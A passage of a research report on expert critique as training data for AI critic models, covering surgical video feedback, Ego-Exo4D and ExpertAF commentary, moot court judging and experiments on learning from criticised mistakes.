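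The language model GPT-4o then reduced the comments to triplets of instrument, action and target. For example, "Use your grasper to gently pull back on the peritoneum" becomes (grasper, gently pull back, peritoneum), where the peritoneum is the lining of the abdomen. Trainers use different words for the same thing, such as "buzz", "burn" and "coagulate", so a second language model grouped the expressions. Grouping them and dropping rare categories cut the number of actions from 1,107 to 21, targets from 251 to 11 and instruments from 114 to 7.

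Next, the researchers trained a model to predict the triplet from ten seconds of video, the type of operation, the current task and the tracked movement of the instruments. They measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best version scored 0.74 for the instrument, 0.63 for the action and 0.79 for the tissue. GPT-4o without this training scored at or just above chance, between 0.50 and 0.52.

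These labels are limited because trainers rarely spell out what they and the trainee can both see. Only 8.2% of the comments yielded an instrument, 20.8% an action and 12.2% a tissue. The model therefore learns partly what trainers tend to mention rather than what is happening in the video.

In the last step, GPT-4o wrote feedback from the video and the predicted triplet. Another language model scored this feedback against what the trainer had said, from 1 (opposite or unsafe) through 3 (admissible) to 5 (a perfect match).

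| Input to GPT-4o | Average | Rated 3 or more | Rated 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and context | 2.17 | 20.6% | 0.3% |
| Context and triplet | 2.33 | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| The same, only where the triplet prediction was confident | 2.44 | 42.0% | 2.9% |

The triplets improve the feedback, but most of it is still rated below admissible. The last row covers only 307 of the 1,405 test cases, so part of its advantage comes from skipping the hard ones. The scale may also be too strict, since equally sound advice loses points if it differs from the trainer's.

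Of 37 outputs rated unsafe, 31 came from cases in which the trainer had told the trainee *not* to do something. Triplets have no place for "don't", so "Don't buzz the ureter", a warning about the tube from the kidney to the bladder, is reduced to an action and a target that read like an instruction to burn it. The researchers propose adding labels for prohibition, degree ("a bit closer") and clinical importance. All the operations came from a single institution, and the researchers share the data only on request, for privacy reasons, so other groups cannot easily check how well the method works elsewhere.

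### The commentary in Ego-Exo4D

The largest example outside surgery is the commentary on the 740 performers in *Ego-Exo4D*. The 52 experts all had coaching or teaching experience, and most had more than ten years in their field. They worked in a way that a surgical coach would recognise:

1. The expert watched the whole video without commenting and planned what to say.
2. On the second viewing, the expert paused whenever there was something to say, typically about seven times per minute of video, and spoke for about four sentences.
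3. The expert could draw on the picture to show what a comment referred to.
4. At the end, the expert scored the performance from 1 to 10 and briefly justified the score.

The experts were instructed to give criticism and teaching advice instead of description, and to comment only on what the video had shown up to that point. Speech recognition software transcribed their recorded comments. Two to five experts commented on each video, so the 117,812 timed comments include more than one expert's view of each performance.

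The experts watched two synchronised videos, one from the performer's glasses and one from the fixed camera with the best view. Unlike trainees in a surgical coaching session, the performers were not there to explain what they were trying to do. The experts' comments are therefore less personal than coaching and depend less on conversation that the dataset doesn't include.

### How ExpertAF turned comments into training examples

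A comment in *Ego-Exo4D* says what was wrong and often what to do about it, but it does not come with a video of the same person doing it right. Ashutosh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *ExpertAF*, built the missing part from other people's performances. Their training examples have three parts: a learner's video, the expert's comment and a video in which someone does better. They made them in four steps:

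1. A language model cut each spoken comment down to one sentence, dropping asides such as "oh, I will give this a five out of ten". It also labelled six body regions as needing improvement, correct or not mentioned.
2. The researchers paired a less skilled performer whom an expert had criticised for, say, the legs with a more skilled performer whom an expert had praised for the legs in the same activity.
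3. They took a short stretch of the learner's video around the comment and searched the other video for the stretch of equal length in which the body's positions matched best. This puts the take-off of one jump shot beside the take-off of another.
4. They kept the five best matches for each criticised moment.

This gave them 25,505 training examples from basketball, football and climbing, and 1,272 for testing. The pairing is clever but loose. An expert may criticise a learner's legs for steps that are too big and praise a professional's for a powerful jump. The labels match even though the second video doesn't show how to fix the learner's steps. The researchers checked the summaries and body regions in the test set by hand, but this would not catch the problem.

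Given only a learner's video, the finished model writes a comment, picks a suitable video of someone performing better and generates a sequence of corrected body positions. When it ranked all 1,272 test videos, the median position of the intended one was 158. Guessing would put it near 636, so the model does better than chance, but a learner would still have to go through many videos to find the right one. The next table compares ExpertAF with a general model trained on the same data and with versions of ExpertAF that each lack one component.

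| Version | Overlap with the expert's comment (ROUGE-L) | Median rank of the intended video (lower is better) | Error in body positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, trained on the same data | 51.7 | 172 | 150 mm |
| ExpertAF | 54.6 | 158 | 135 mm |
| ExpertAF without matching in time | 51.5 | 180 | 153 mm |
| ExpertAF with one fixed correct pose per activity | 52.6 | 184 | 150 mm |

Without the matching in step 3, ExpertAF does slightly worse than the general model on all three measures, so its advantage depends on matching the right moments. The last row suggests that a correct example close to what the learner was doing is more useful than showing every learner the same ideal performance.

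Word overlap is a poor measure of whether advice is right, so five people per sport also rated the outputs, and they preferred ExpertAF to the alternatives. ExpertAF did better on easily visible faults, such as a wrong hand angle, than on remarks such as "the climber looks fatigued".

### What models could do by late 2026

Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *X-AQA*, trained one model on 40,163 examples from 22 collections, including *Ego-Exo4D* and others covering competitive sport, physiotherapy and surgical suturing. They measured how closely the model's ranking of performances matched the ranking from human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

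| Model | New videos from familiar collections | Collections absent from X-AQA's training data |
|---|---|---|
| X-AQA | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Training on expert judgements clearly helps with the kinds of performance it covered. Most of that advantage disappears on new collections, one of which consists of surgical tasks, and two of the general models do at least as well there. None of the three commercial models is its maker's strongest, so the table does not show the limit of what AI can do. But it suggests that developers cannot trust a critic trained on basketball and climbing to judge surgery.

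Written scoring rules also helped. When Ding and colleagues included them in training and testing, the model's accuracy at sorting unfamiliar performances into categories such as "correct" and "incorrect" rose from 0.47 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, so experts' rules may carry over to new material better than their individual verdicts do. For written feedback, the model scored 0.868 on unfamiliar material before training and 0.871 after. The benchmark only measures similarity to a reference text, so these scores are almost no evidence of whether training improved the model's advice.

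*Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* reports a trial in which practising surgeons removed gallbladders either with an AI-based coaching programme or while learning on their own. By their fifth recorded operation, the median performance score was 40 with coaching and 38 without (p = 0.032). The difference was larger for a safety step that involves exposing certain structures before cutting anything. Seven of nine coached surgeons scored well on this step, compared with one of nine in the other group. The trial was small and did not compare the programme with a human coach.

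### Matching a comment to what it is about

A model has to learn from what the expert was speaking about. The timestamp only records when the expert spoke, and the subject of the comment may appear elsewhere in the video or not at all.

In the simplest case, the expert comments some time after the mistake. For example, a climber puts a foot on a poor hold at 12 seconds and slips at 20, and the expert stops the video at 21 to criticise the foot placement. If a developer makes a clip from the five seconds before and after the comment, it runs from 16 to 26 seconds and shows the slip but not the placement that caused it. A model trained on many such clips could learn to criticise foot placement whenever it sees a slip. It would often be right, but it would miss every bad placement that had not yet led to a slip. This is a serious defect for oversight, which is meant to catch mistakes before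 they do damage.

A longer clip only partly solves the problem. At seven comments a minute, a new one arrives about every nine seconds, so a 20-second clip will usually contain the subjects of two or three. Footage after the comment is also wasted, because the experts in *Ego-Exo4D* spoke only about what they had already seen. Clips for live surgical comments, however, need to include what follows the comment, since "now pull back gently" refers to what comes next.

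Omissions are harder for a model to detect. If an expert says that a basketball player never looked up, no single frame shows the fault, so the model has to identify what should have happened and detect that it didn't. A matching example without the fault can help, because it shows the missing action. When Ashutosh and colleagues gave their model the better performance as well as the learner's, its comments came slightly closer to the experts' (55.7 against 54.6 on the overlap measure). They excluded cooking because advice about a different ingredient or an extra step may refer to something that never appears in the video.

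Some comments depend on things that the camera did not capture. *Ego-Exo4D* partly addresses this problem with labels on its plain descriptions of actions. Annotators marked whether each action was visible from the performer's glasses and which fixed camera showed it best, because a model may be unable to learn an action from a camera that missed it. The experts' critiques do not have these labels. In surgery, the missing information may be medical. The reviewers in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a study of kidney operations, did not receive details of the patient or the tumour because these might have identified the patient, so they had to judge a surgeon's choices without some of the facts behind them.

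Training a model to reproduce an expert's comment rewards guessing if the clip does not contain the evidence for that comment. The model may learn to tell climbers that they are tired because experts often say so. A better record would store the start and end of the criticised act separately from the time of the comment. It would also mark whether the expert is describing an act, an omission or a prohibition, and whether the evidence is visible in the clip. If the evidence is not visible, the developer can add the missing fact to the context or leave the comment out of the target text.

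## What does feedback on a legal moot contain?

Law students practise courtroom argument in moots. *Hardly a moot point* (Huxley-Binns, 2010) defines a moot as a mock appeal on a point of law. Students receive a set of facts, the lower courts' decisions and a ground of appeal, and argue one side as if they were in an appeal court. The people acting as judges may be professors, practising lawyers, real judges or older students.

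A moot has no witnesses and usually takes the facts as settled, so criticism concerns the legal argument, the answers to the judges' questions and the delivery. A mock trial rehearses an earlier stage of a case, when the facts are still in dispute. Students question witnesses, often played by other students, and try to convince a jury.

### Questions, scores and comments

Moot judges give feedback by asking questions during the argument, filling in a score sheet and commenting afterwards. At the University of Saskatchewan, for example, each first-year student has 15 minutes to argue and answer questions. According to USask Law, the judges then leave the bench and return to comment on each student's structure, clarity and delivery.

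It is hard to tell whether a moot judge's question is a criticism. Real appeal judges usually ask questions to help them decide the case. Kritchevsky (2006), in *Judging*, points out that moot judges have no case to decide, so they often ask questions to test a student's knowledge or composure. Keyes and Whincop (1997), in *The Moot Reconceived*, add that many people think a good moot involves a sustained attack by the judge, but an unsure student may take that attack as a sign that the argument is wrong. A developer would make the same mistake by treating every hard question as evidence of a bad answer.

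Scores are hard to interpret because each total combines marks for several things. In Keyes and Whincop's own moots, 40 of the 100 marks were for the quality of the advocacy, 35 for the written legal argument and 5 each for five smaller items, such as court etiquette. Half of the marks went to the team as a whole, so a student's total partly reflected other people's work. A high score also doesn't mean that the judge agreed with the argument, since the US National Moot Court Competition, for example, tells its judges not to let their own views of the case affect their marks.

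The comments after the moot most resemble a supervisor's or coach's critique, but their quality varies. Kritchevsky, who instructs student judges, finds that inexperienced ones tend to talk about eye contact and hand gestures because these are easier to notice than a gap in the reasoning.

### The four-step critique

The standard method of giving feedback in American trial advocacy courses comes from the National Institute for Trial Advocacy (NITA), a training organisation founded in the early 1970s. Advocacy Teaching Blog (2013) described it as by far the most dominant technique after 40 years of use. *From Voyeur to Lawyer* (Behan, 2008), a law professor's account based on NITA's teacher training manual, lists the steps as headnote, playback, prescription and rationale.

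The method also works for a moot. Suppose a student representing a tenant who fell on an unlit staircase asks the court to rule that landlords must light shared stairs. A judge asks whether the rule would also cover the car park across the road. The student replies, "With respect, this case is about a staircase." The table shows how an instructor might respond, and where each step of the response would go in the data record used for the counselling example.

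| Step | What the instructor says | Field in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Headnote: name one point | "I'd like to talk about answering hypothetical questions." | None, but it could fill a new field for the type of fault |
| Playback: repeat the advocate's words | "The judge asked about the car park, and you said, 'With respect, this case is about a staircase.'" | Act, with the judge's question as context |
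| Prescription: offer a remedy | "Answer first: 'No, Your Honour. The duty covers only stairs and corridors inside the building.'" | Correction |
| Rationale: give the reason | "The judge wants to know where your rule stops. If you don't say, the court may fear that it has no limit." | Critique |

Playback largely solves the problem of matching a comment to what it is about. The instructor may speak several minutes after the mistake, but a program can search the transcript for the words the instructor repeats. This works less well for omissions, such as an objection the student failed to make, because there are no words to repeat. NITA uses playback for a different reason, to stop students from arguing that the instructor misheard them. American Inns of Court's *Faculty Orientation and Training Materials* put the reason before the remedy. They also tell instructors to divide a sheet of paper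 in two and write what the student did on the right and their own thoughts on the left, which is already close to a data record.

### What the method leaves out

Instructors using this method address only one or two faults per performance. In the American Inns of Court programme, a student performs for five to ten minutes and each critique lasts no more than two and a half minutes. Instructors choose the biggest problem they can fix in that time. A serious misunderstanding of the law might take half an hour to untangle, so an instructor may skip it and critique a badly phrased question instead. If a developer treated every uncriticised passage as sound, a critic model trained on these critiques would learn to overlook the faults that are hardest to explain.

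Under the same guidelines, a second instructor should not repeat the first one's point. Instructors who later review the video ask the student how the live critique went, partly to avoid contradicting it. This makes sense for teaching, but it means that two experts' comments on one performance are not independent, so they can't be used to tell whether the experts would have agreed.

The video reviewers are also told to focus on physical aspects such as voice, posture and mannerisms rather than substance, and may turn off the sound to do so. An archive of their comments would therefore contain little about legal reasoning, even though the reviewers are experts watching recorded practice. Students mostly hear comments on substance in the room straight after the performance. Many of those comments probably leave no record, since students can benefit without a transcript.

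Sometimes the instructor also needs to know what the student intended. In an example from the guidelines, a student asks their own witness 23 leading questions (questions that suggest the answer), which lawyers should generally avoid with their own witnesses. The instructor might conclude that the student can't phrase an open question, but the student may have done it deliberately because the opponent never objected. In that case, the useful comment is that a witness who only says "yes" and "no" is less convincing. The supervisors whom Chaszczewicz and colleagues interviewed asked about goals for the same reason.

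Behan recommends letting students repeat a performance immediately until they get it right. If someone recorded the attempts before and after a critique, they would have a flawed and a better version of the same task by the same person. *Ego-Exo4D* and *ExpertAF* did not have such pairs.

### Does moot feedback improve advocacy?

There is little evidence on this question. Keyes and Whincop argued that feedback in a traditional moot comes too late, because the student has already finished the exercise. They added a preliminary hearing about two weeks before the main one, at which the judge commented on each team's outline and advised them which arguments to drop or strengthen. Of the 104 tax law students who took part, 100 returned a questionnaire. Of these, 98% said the preliminary hearing had helped them write their submission, and 92% said the moot had improved their advocacy.

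There was no comparison group, and no independent rater assessed the students' advocacy before and after. *Mooting within the curriculum as a vehicle for learning* (2014) also relied on a survey and interviews about students' impressions. These impressions are weak evidence, because the counsellors studied by Miller and colleagues could barely judge their own skill. Wolski (2009) notes in *Beyond Mooting* that law schools use moots mainly for final assessment rather than feedback, which leaves few second performances to check for improvement. Feedback in therapy and surgery has been tested in randomised trials, though imperfect ones, while the case for moot judges' comments rests mostly on the opinions of teachers and students.

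### Language models as moot judges

Some law schools use language models as practice judges. Eckart (2025), in *AI for Oral Advocacy*, describes a version of ChatGPT at Suffolk University that takes in the case documents, asks which side the student represents and questions the student in writing. Case Western Reserve University's *With AI, we can … Find our most confident voice* (2025) reports on an AI-judged competition with 64 students from 27 law schools. At the National University of Singapore, students practise questioning witnesses with chatbots. According to Cheong (2025), in *AI Praxis Learn Engage Advocate*, the students asked for feedback on their attempts, which the chatbots did not yet provide. These accounts describe satisfied users but do not measure whether their advocacy improved.

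*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* tests simulated questions in more detail. The researchers took 62 US Supreme Court cases from the first half of 2024 and built eight simulators from five language models. Some simulators had only instructions, while others could also search the case files and look up justices' voting records. Many questions may be reasonable at any point in an argument, so comparing each simulated question with the real one was not enough. They also asked people which of two questions was more realistic, checked which legal issues the questions covered, and planted faults in the advocate's last answer to see whether the simulated justice would object.

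| Test in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* | Result |
|---|---|
| Covers some part of an issue raised in the real argument | Over 60% of issues for five of the eight simulators |
| Covers every part of the issue | 41% of issues at best |
| Challenges a planted flaw in reasoning | Over 80% of cases for seven of ten types of flaw, for the best models |
| Objects to a breach of courtroom manners | Under 40% of cases |
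| Objects when the advocate starts arguing for the other side | Under 10% of cases |

Four simulators did better than the real justices in the realism comparisons, partly because real justices sometimes make only a procedural remark. The coverage figures are less certain because gpt-oss-120b, the model that decided whether a question covered an issue, was also the basis of the top-scoring simulator on that measure. The two simulators built on gpt-oss-120b came last in the human comparisons and often confused which side the advocate was on.

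The simulated questions were generally more combative than the real ones, yet the simulators rarely detected when an advocate abandoned the case. A tough tone therefore doesn't show that a model is checking the argument. *Facts & Fictions*, a summary of the same research by Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, adds that the simulators almost never asked hypothetical questions, such as the one about the car park. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

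Zhang and colleagues wrote the summary partly in response to Neal Katyal, a lawyer who argued against President Trump's tariffs before the Supreme Court in 2025. ABA Journal's *Neal Katyal draws criticism over TED Talk revealing AI use in SCOTUS* reports that Katyal credited the win to an AI system trained on 25 years of justices' questions and opinions. One win can't show whether rehearsing with the system helped. A critic cited by Zhang and colleagues objected that many of the system's predictions matched the justices' actual questions only in topic.

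There is less research on models that assess a speech after hearing it. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared language models with human judges of debate speeches. The models gave lower scores overall and separated strong speeches from weak ones more sharply. They also ranked the sources of the speeches differently from the judges. The comparison used a single overall score, so it shows little about whether a model could explain what was wrong with a speech.

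### Persuasion and correctness

In a moot, both sides may have a reasonable case, and competitors often have to argue each side in turn, so the judge marks how well they argue. That can easily become a mark for how well they perform, whereas a surgeon who tears a blood vessel has made a mistake whether or not the reviewer likes their style. Joyner (2012), in *Why I Won't Attend the Jessup Competition Again*, complains that students in this international law moot could confidently cite "Kryptonian law" and do just as well, and blames judges who don't know the subject. This is one professor's experience, but Kritchevsky cites similar complaints from judges and teachers, and describes how students who win by being glib can join the moot court board and judge the next year's students by the same standard.

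Knowledgeable judges can also be wrong. Keyes and Whincop warn that a judge who hears an unorthodox but arguable point for the first time may simply reject it. Kritchevsky sees the same risk when judges prepare only from the bench brief, a summary of the arguments that the organisers expect. A critic model with a fixed list of expected arguments could make this mistake thousands of times.

Students also receive contradictory advice. One judge tells a student to stop using their hands, and the next tells the same student to relax and use them. Kritchevsky thinks both judges probably mean that natural gestures help and constant movement distracts. Other contradictions arise because the right advice depends on the audience. Former Chief Justice Rehnquist advised lawyers to explain the facts if the court hasn't read the written arguments, but not to spend time on the facts if it has.

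Suppose a dataset contains the advice "start with the facts" 50 times and "skip the facts" 50 times, with no context. A model trained to reproduce the advice does best by giving each answer half the time. If the data also includes whether the judges had read the written arguments, the model can learn when each piece of advice applies. Reasons for corrections and descriptions of the audience are therefore more important in moot records than in surgery records. Even with this information, some differences will be matters of taste, and the spread of judges' scores is a separate problem.

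### Which AI systems could this critique help to oversee?

Moot critique seems best suited to AI systems that argue a position and answer challenges to it. In oversight by debate, the judge needs to recognise the better-supported answer even when the other model sounds more convincing. A reward model trained on moot scores could make this harder by favouring polish. Overseers need more help seeing through good advocacy than models need producing it. In *Automating oral argument*, Unikowsky had the AI model Claude answer questions as the advocate in a Supreme Court case and already judged its performance outstanding.

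A moot judge who knows the case file can point out that an advocate invented a fact, left out a damaging one or avoided a question. Other people can check these comments against the file and the transcript, and a critic model could learn from them to catch the same faults in an AI system's argument. Comments about confidence, pacing or eye contact would be more useful for training a model to coach speakers. A developer would therefore need to label each comment as being about accuracy, responsiveness or delivery, and exclude delivery comments from any score for truthfulness.

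Moot feedback suits AI systems that give advice less well. A moot competitor has to make the assigned side look strong, but someone considering an appeal needs to hear about the weaknesses in their case before paying for one. The judges' questions may be more useful here than the comments, because a good adviser should raise the same difficulties before a judge does.

Moots could also produce critique of AI systems' own arguments. International Law Reporter's *Charlotin & Ridi* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used two language models to generate ten written arguments and, with the organisers' permission, added them anonymously to the entries in the Jessup competition. If judges in such an experiment also explained their marks, developers would get expert comments on AI systems' mistakes, which may differ from students' mistakes.

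## Do people learn more from criticised mistakes than from clean examples?

In most experiments, people who watched or studied mistakes ended up about as skilled as people who saw only good work. Mistakes were more useful when learners found out what was wrong, and perhaps when the later task differed from the one they had watched. But few of the experiments used an expert's detailed comments. Most tested something simpler, such as telling learners whether they had judged a performance correctly.

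### Watching flawed and flawless procedures

In *The impacts of observing flawed and flawless demonstrations on clinical skill learning*, Domuracki, Wong and colleagues (2015) taught 39 medical trainees to insert a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein. None had done it before. Each trainee watched and assessed videos every day for four days. One group saw an expert who made no errors, a second saw a mixture of flawless and faulty performances, and a third saw the same mixture and was also told whether its assessments were correct. Everyone then inserted a line in a simulation.

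The groups did equally well on a checklist of steps, averaging 20.3 out of 25. On a global rating of skill, the third group did better than both of the others (p = 0.018), while the mixture alone had no advantage over the expert videos. Faulty performances therefore helped only when trainees were told whether they had assessed them correctly. The same feedback might have helped the expert-video group just as much, but that group didn't receive it. The trial also doesn't show how long the advantage lasted, because the test came soon after the four days of viewing.

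Harris, Vine and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of observing novice and expert performance*, tested videos without commentary. They asked 120 medical students to use a surgical robot to move a ring along a curved wire without touching the wire. Between two attempts, each student watched a video of a novice, an expert or both in turn, or did a word search. Students who watched only the novice did as well as those who watched only the expert, and both groups made fewer errors per second than the word-search group. The mixed video had no clear advantage over the word search. A week later, no group was significantly better than any other, and the groups also performed alike on two new tasks.

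Mistakes in this exercise need little explanation, because anyone can see the ring touch the wire. The result may not apply to faults that take expertise to notice, such as a counsellor reassuring a client too early.

Harris and colleagues had expected flawed performances to help more. They cite an earlier experiment by LeBel and colleagues on simulated orthopaedic surgery, in which students who had watched a novice did better a week later than those who had watched an expert. In another experiment, on a simple timing task, Rohbanfard and Proteau found that watching a mixture of novice and expert worked best. Welsher (2015), in *The Impact of Variability in Observational Practice on Skill Learning*, tested this mixture on first-year medical students learning a common surgical skill. The students improved whichever performer they watched, and Welsher concluded that an expert may be the best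 choice.

### Good and bad scenes in conversation training

The case for showing trainees mistakes is stronger in training for conversations, where people rarely meet exactly the situation they practised. In *Effects of Stimulus Variability on Trainee Outcomes*, Baldwin (1988) ran a course in assertive communication for 72 students. Everyone received six rules and watched four showings of filmed scenes. Half the students saw only effective behaviour, such as a man getting a car dealer to repair his brakes properly. The other half also saw him handle the situation badly. Baldwin then tested the students in several ways.

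| Test | When | Effect of including bad scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Written test on the rules | Same day | No significant difference |
| Role-play copying the good brake-repair scene | Same day | Worse |
| Role-play of a new situation | About four weeks later | No significant difference |
| Resisting a pushy magazine seller, without knowing it was a test | About four weeks later | Better |

The differences were large. Whether students had seen bad scenes accounted for 25% of the variation in how well they copied the model and 23% of the variation in how assertively they dealt with the seller.

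Repetition could explain some of the disadvantage in copying among students who saw the bad version, since those who saw only good scenes saw the brake-repair scene up to four times. But it does not explain all of it, because two groups saw that scene exactly twice, and the group that also saw a second good scene copied the brake-repair scene better than the group that also saw the bad version.

The advantage is also less certain than it looks. Both later tests involved a new situation, but the bad scenes helped in only one. The students may have been more careful in the role-play because they knew someone was assessing them, which could have hidden a difference in what they did unprompted. Baldwin also treated this part of the analysis as exploratory because the number of comparisons raised the risk of a chance finding.

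No expert commented on the scenes, so the students had to compare them with the rules on their own. After each scene, they wrote down the relevant behaviour. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding mistakes when every learner already has a written standard, not the effect of critique.

A later meta-analysis by Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan (2005) supports the trade-off between copying and adapting. QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training*, a summary for child welfare agencies, reports its conclusion that showing both good and bad behaviour makes the rules harder to learn but improves how people use the skill at work. Where a task has only one correct method, trainers should show only that method. A therapist or an advocate has to adapt to the other person, so bad examples should help them more than they help someone learning a fixed sequence of steps.

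### Do bad examples need good ones alongside them?

Russ-Eft and Zucchelli (1987), in *When Wrong is Alright*, compared two good scenes with a bad scene followed by a good one. Their 20 participants learned skills such as listening with understanding, and the two sequences led to similar recall and performance. In related academic studies they summarise, people who saw two bad scenes could neither recall nor perform the behaviour they were meant to learn. Showing a bad scene after a good one did not improve recall.

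Russ-Eft and Zucchelli recommend showing the bad example first and the good one second, but they worked for a company that developed this kind of training, and they give few details of the related studies. Their finding about two bad scenes also seems to conflict with the robot experiment, in which students learned from a novice alone. This may be because the tasks differ. A student who sees a ring touch a wire learns what to avoid and can infer what to do, but a badly handled complaint doesn't show what the person should have said, so the learner also needs a correction or a good example.

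Good examples alone can be enough for a simple conversational skill. Baldwin describes a 1977 study in which Alssid and Hutchison taught counsellors to ask questions. Those who saw only good examples reproduced the skill better than those who saw good and bad ones. However, the first group also saw more material relevant to the task, and the study tested only whether the counsellors could reproduce what they had watched.

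### Wrong solutions in mathematics

Much more research exists on *worked examples*, written solutions that students study step by step. An erroneous example contains a mistake for the student to find, explain or correct. Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025), in *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, pooled 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with solving problems. The erroneous examples had a small advantage of 0.136 standard deviations, so the average student who studied them would outscore about 55% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no difference.

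The advantage was larger when the materials explained the error or asked students to explain it than when they did neither. This is some of the best evidence for commentary on mistakes because it draws on many experiments. But it doesn't show that an expert has to write the explanation, because it groups students' own explanations with those in the materials.

A second meta-analysis, *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023), found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations from worked examples of all kinds. In this analysis, however, the benefit was larger in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used incorrect ones, alone or with correct ones. The benefit was also smaller when the materials asked students to explain the examples to themselves.

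The two results on correct and incorrect examples are partly compatible. Barbieri and colleagues compared results across studies, and the studies that used incorrect examples may also differ from the others in their students, topics or comparison groups. Alemdag and colleagues used experiments that tested incorrect examples directly, but they combined comparisons with correct examples and comparisons with problem-solving, so the small average advantage they found does not establish an advantage over correct examples alone.

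The conflict over explanation is harder to resolve. Alemdag and colleagues looked only at erroneous examples, while Barbieri and colleagues included correct ones. Perhaps a mistake gives students something worth explaining, while explaining a clear, correct solution is mostly extra work. If so, commentary would be more valuable on flawed work than on clean work.

Individual studies do not always find a benefit. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues added erroneous examples to an online fractions tutor and found no improvement. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, students who saw both incorrect and correct examples did not learn significantly more than students who saw only correct ones. After the lessons, about 36% of students were still highly confident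 when they made errors.

Prior knowledge also made some difference in the decimals study. Students with few misconceptions learned the procedures better when they saw incorrect and correct examples one after another than when they had to compare them directly. For students with many misconceptions, the arrangement didn't matter. *Wrong answers, right learning*, from the university UMPI, summarises a review of 40 studies in mathematics, medicine and science. It also reports that the benefit depends on prior knowledge, as well as on the difficulty of the task and the prompts and feedback given.

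### Making one's own mistakes

All of these learners studied someone else's mistakes, but in *error management training* people make their own. Trainees on a software course, for example, learn a few basic functions and then attempt difficult tasks without instructions. The trainer doesn't help when something goes wrong, but repeats statements such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!"

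Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants. They compared error management training, which encourages trainees to make errors, with step-by-step instruction and with exploration without that encouragement. Error management training had an overall advantage of 0.44 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.56 on tasks after the training and 0.80 on tasks that needed a different solution from the ones trainees had practised.

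These figures are not evidence for showing people recordings of other people's mistakes. Keith and Frese think the method works because trainees who make an error have to stay calm, work out the cause and try something else. Someone watching a recording doesn't have to do any of this. The 0.136 from Alemdag and colleagues is more relevant, although the comparison groups differ.

People don't always benefit even from their own mistakes. In one study that Keith and Frese cite, people who learned an electronic search task step by step did about 0.75 standard deviations better than those who learned through errors. In another, on decision-making, people told to avoid errors did 0.50 standard deviations better.

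Keith and Frese argue that trainees must be able to tell from the task itself that they have made an error, since no trainer points it out. Software often makes errors obvious. Research on other kinds of learning suggests a similar condition. Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia, in *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning*, conclude that making errors can improve learning if corrective feedback follows. Metcalfe (2024) notes that without such feedback, people who get a test question wrong rarely answer it correctly the next time. A therapist whose client politely changes the subject may never learn that anything went wrong, so a supervisor has to supply the feedback.

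### When criticism does harm

Feedback can also lower performance. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled several hundred comparisons and found that feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of them. Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and towards the person. If they are right, a comment on the task, such as "that reply closed the subject", is less likely to do harm than a comment on the person, such as "you don't listen".

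People may also stop paying attention when they fail. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019), in *Not Learning From Failure*, asked people questions with only two possible answers and told them whether they were right, so either kind of feedback revealed the correct answer. People still learned less when told they were wrong. But when they watched someone else answer, they learned as much from that person's failures as from the successes.

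The person in a recording may be too upset or defensive to learn much from a critique of it, while other trainees can study the same critique without feeling that it is about them. A collection of criticised recordings is therefore useful beyond the original supervision session, though reusing it raises questions of consent.

In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, students who worked with erroneous examples were more confused and frustrated than students who solved problems, and these feelings were associated with lower test scores. The erroneous-example group still learned more overall. A trainer who judged materials by how students felt might therefore drop ones that worked.

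### How much does the commentary contribute?

Guérard-Poirier, Meloche-Dumas and colleagues (2023), in *The exploration of remote simulation strategies for the acquisition of psychomotor skills*, came closest to separating the effect of flaws from that of commentary. They randomly assigned 60 medical students in Montreal to four groups, all learning to close a wound with a continuous stitch just under the skin. Over three days, the students could watch their group's eight videos as often as they liked. One group saw an expert working without errors. The other three saw six faulty performances and two good ones.

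One of these three groups watched the videos alone. The second group had to comment on every video in an online forum, where students could read and answer each other's comments. The third group did the same, but a surgeon also added comments and feedback. Afterwards, all the students filmed their first attempt at the stitch on a practice pad at home. Another surgeon scored the films without knowing which group each student was in.

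| Videos and commentary | Overall rating (out of 40) | Checklist (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean videos, alone | 18.7 | 12.1 |
| Mostly faulty videos, alone | 18.0 | 12.7 |
| Mostly faulty videos, discussed with other students | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Mostly faulty videos, discussed with students and a surgeon | 25.7 | 18.1 |

Comparing discussed mistakes with uncommented clean videos, as in the tempting experiment with only two groups, gives a difference of 7.8 points on the overall rating. The extra group makes it possible to split that difference:

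26.5 − 18.7 = (26.5 − 18.0) + (18.0 − 18.7) = 8.5 − 0.7.

Discussion accounts for the whole advantage, and the faulty videos on their own made no significant difference.

The result for the surgeon's comments gives less reason to pay experts. The group with the surgeon's comments scored 0.8 points lower on the overall rating and 1.7 points higher on the checklist than the group without them, and neither difference was significant. With about 15 students per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The planted errors, such as putting the wrong finger through the needle holder or tying a loose knot, were also fairly easy to name, and the students already had a checklist that covered many of them. An expert may add more when beginners can't see the fault or don't know why it matters.

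For these students, "discussion" involved writing comments, reading other people's and probably spending longer thinking about the videos. The benefit could come from any of these, and some of it might disappear if students only read a finished critique.

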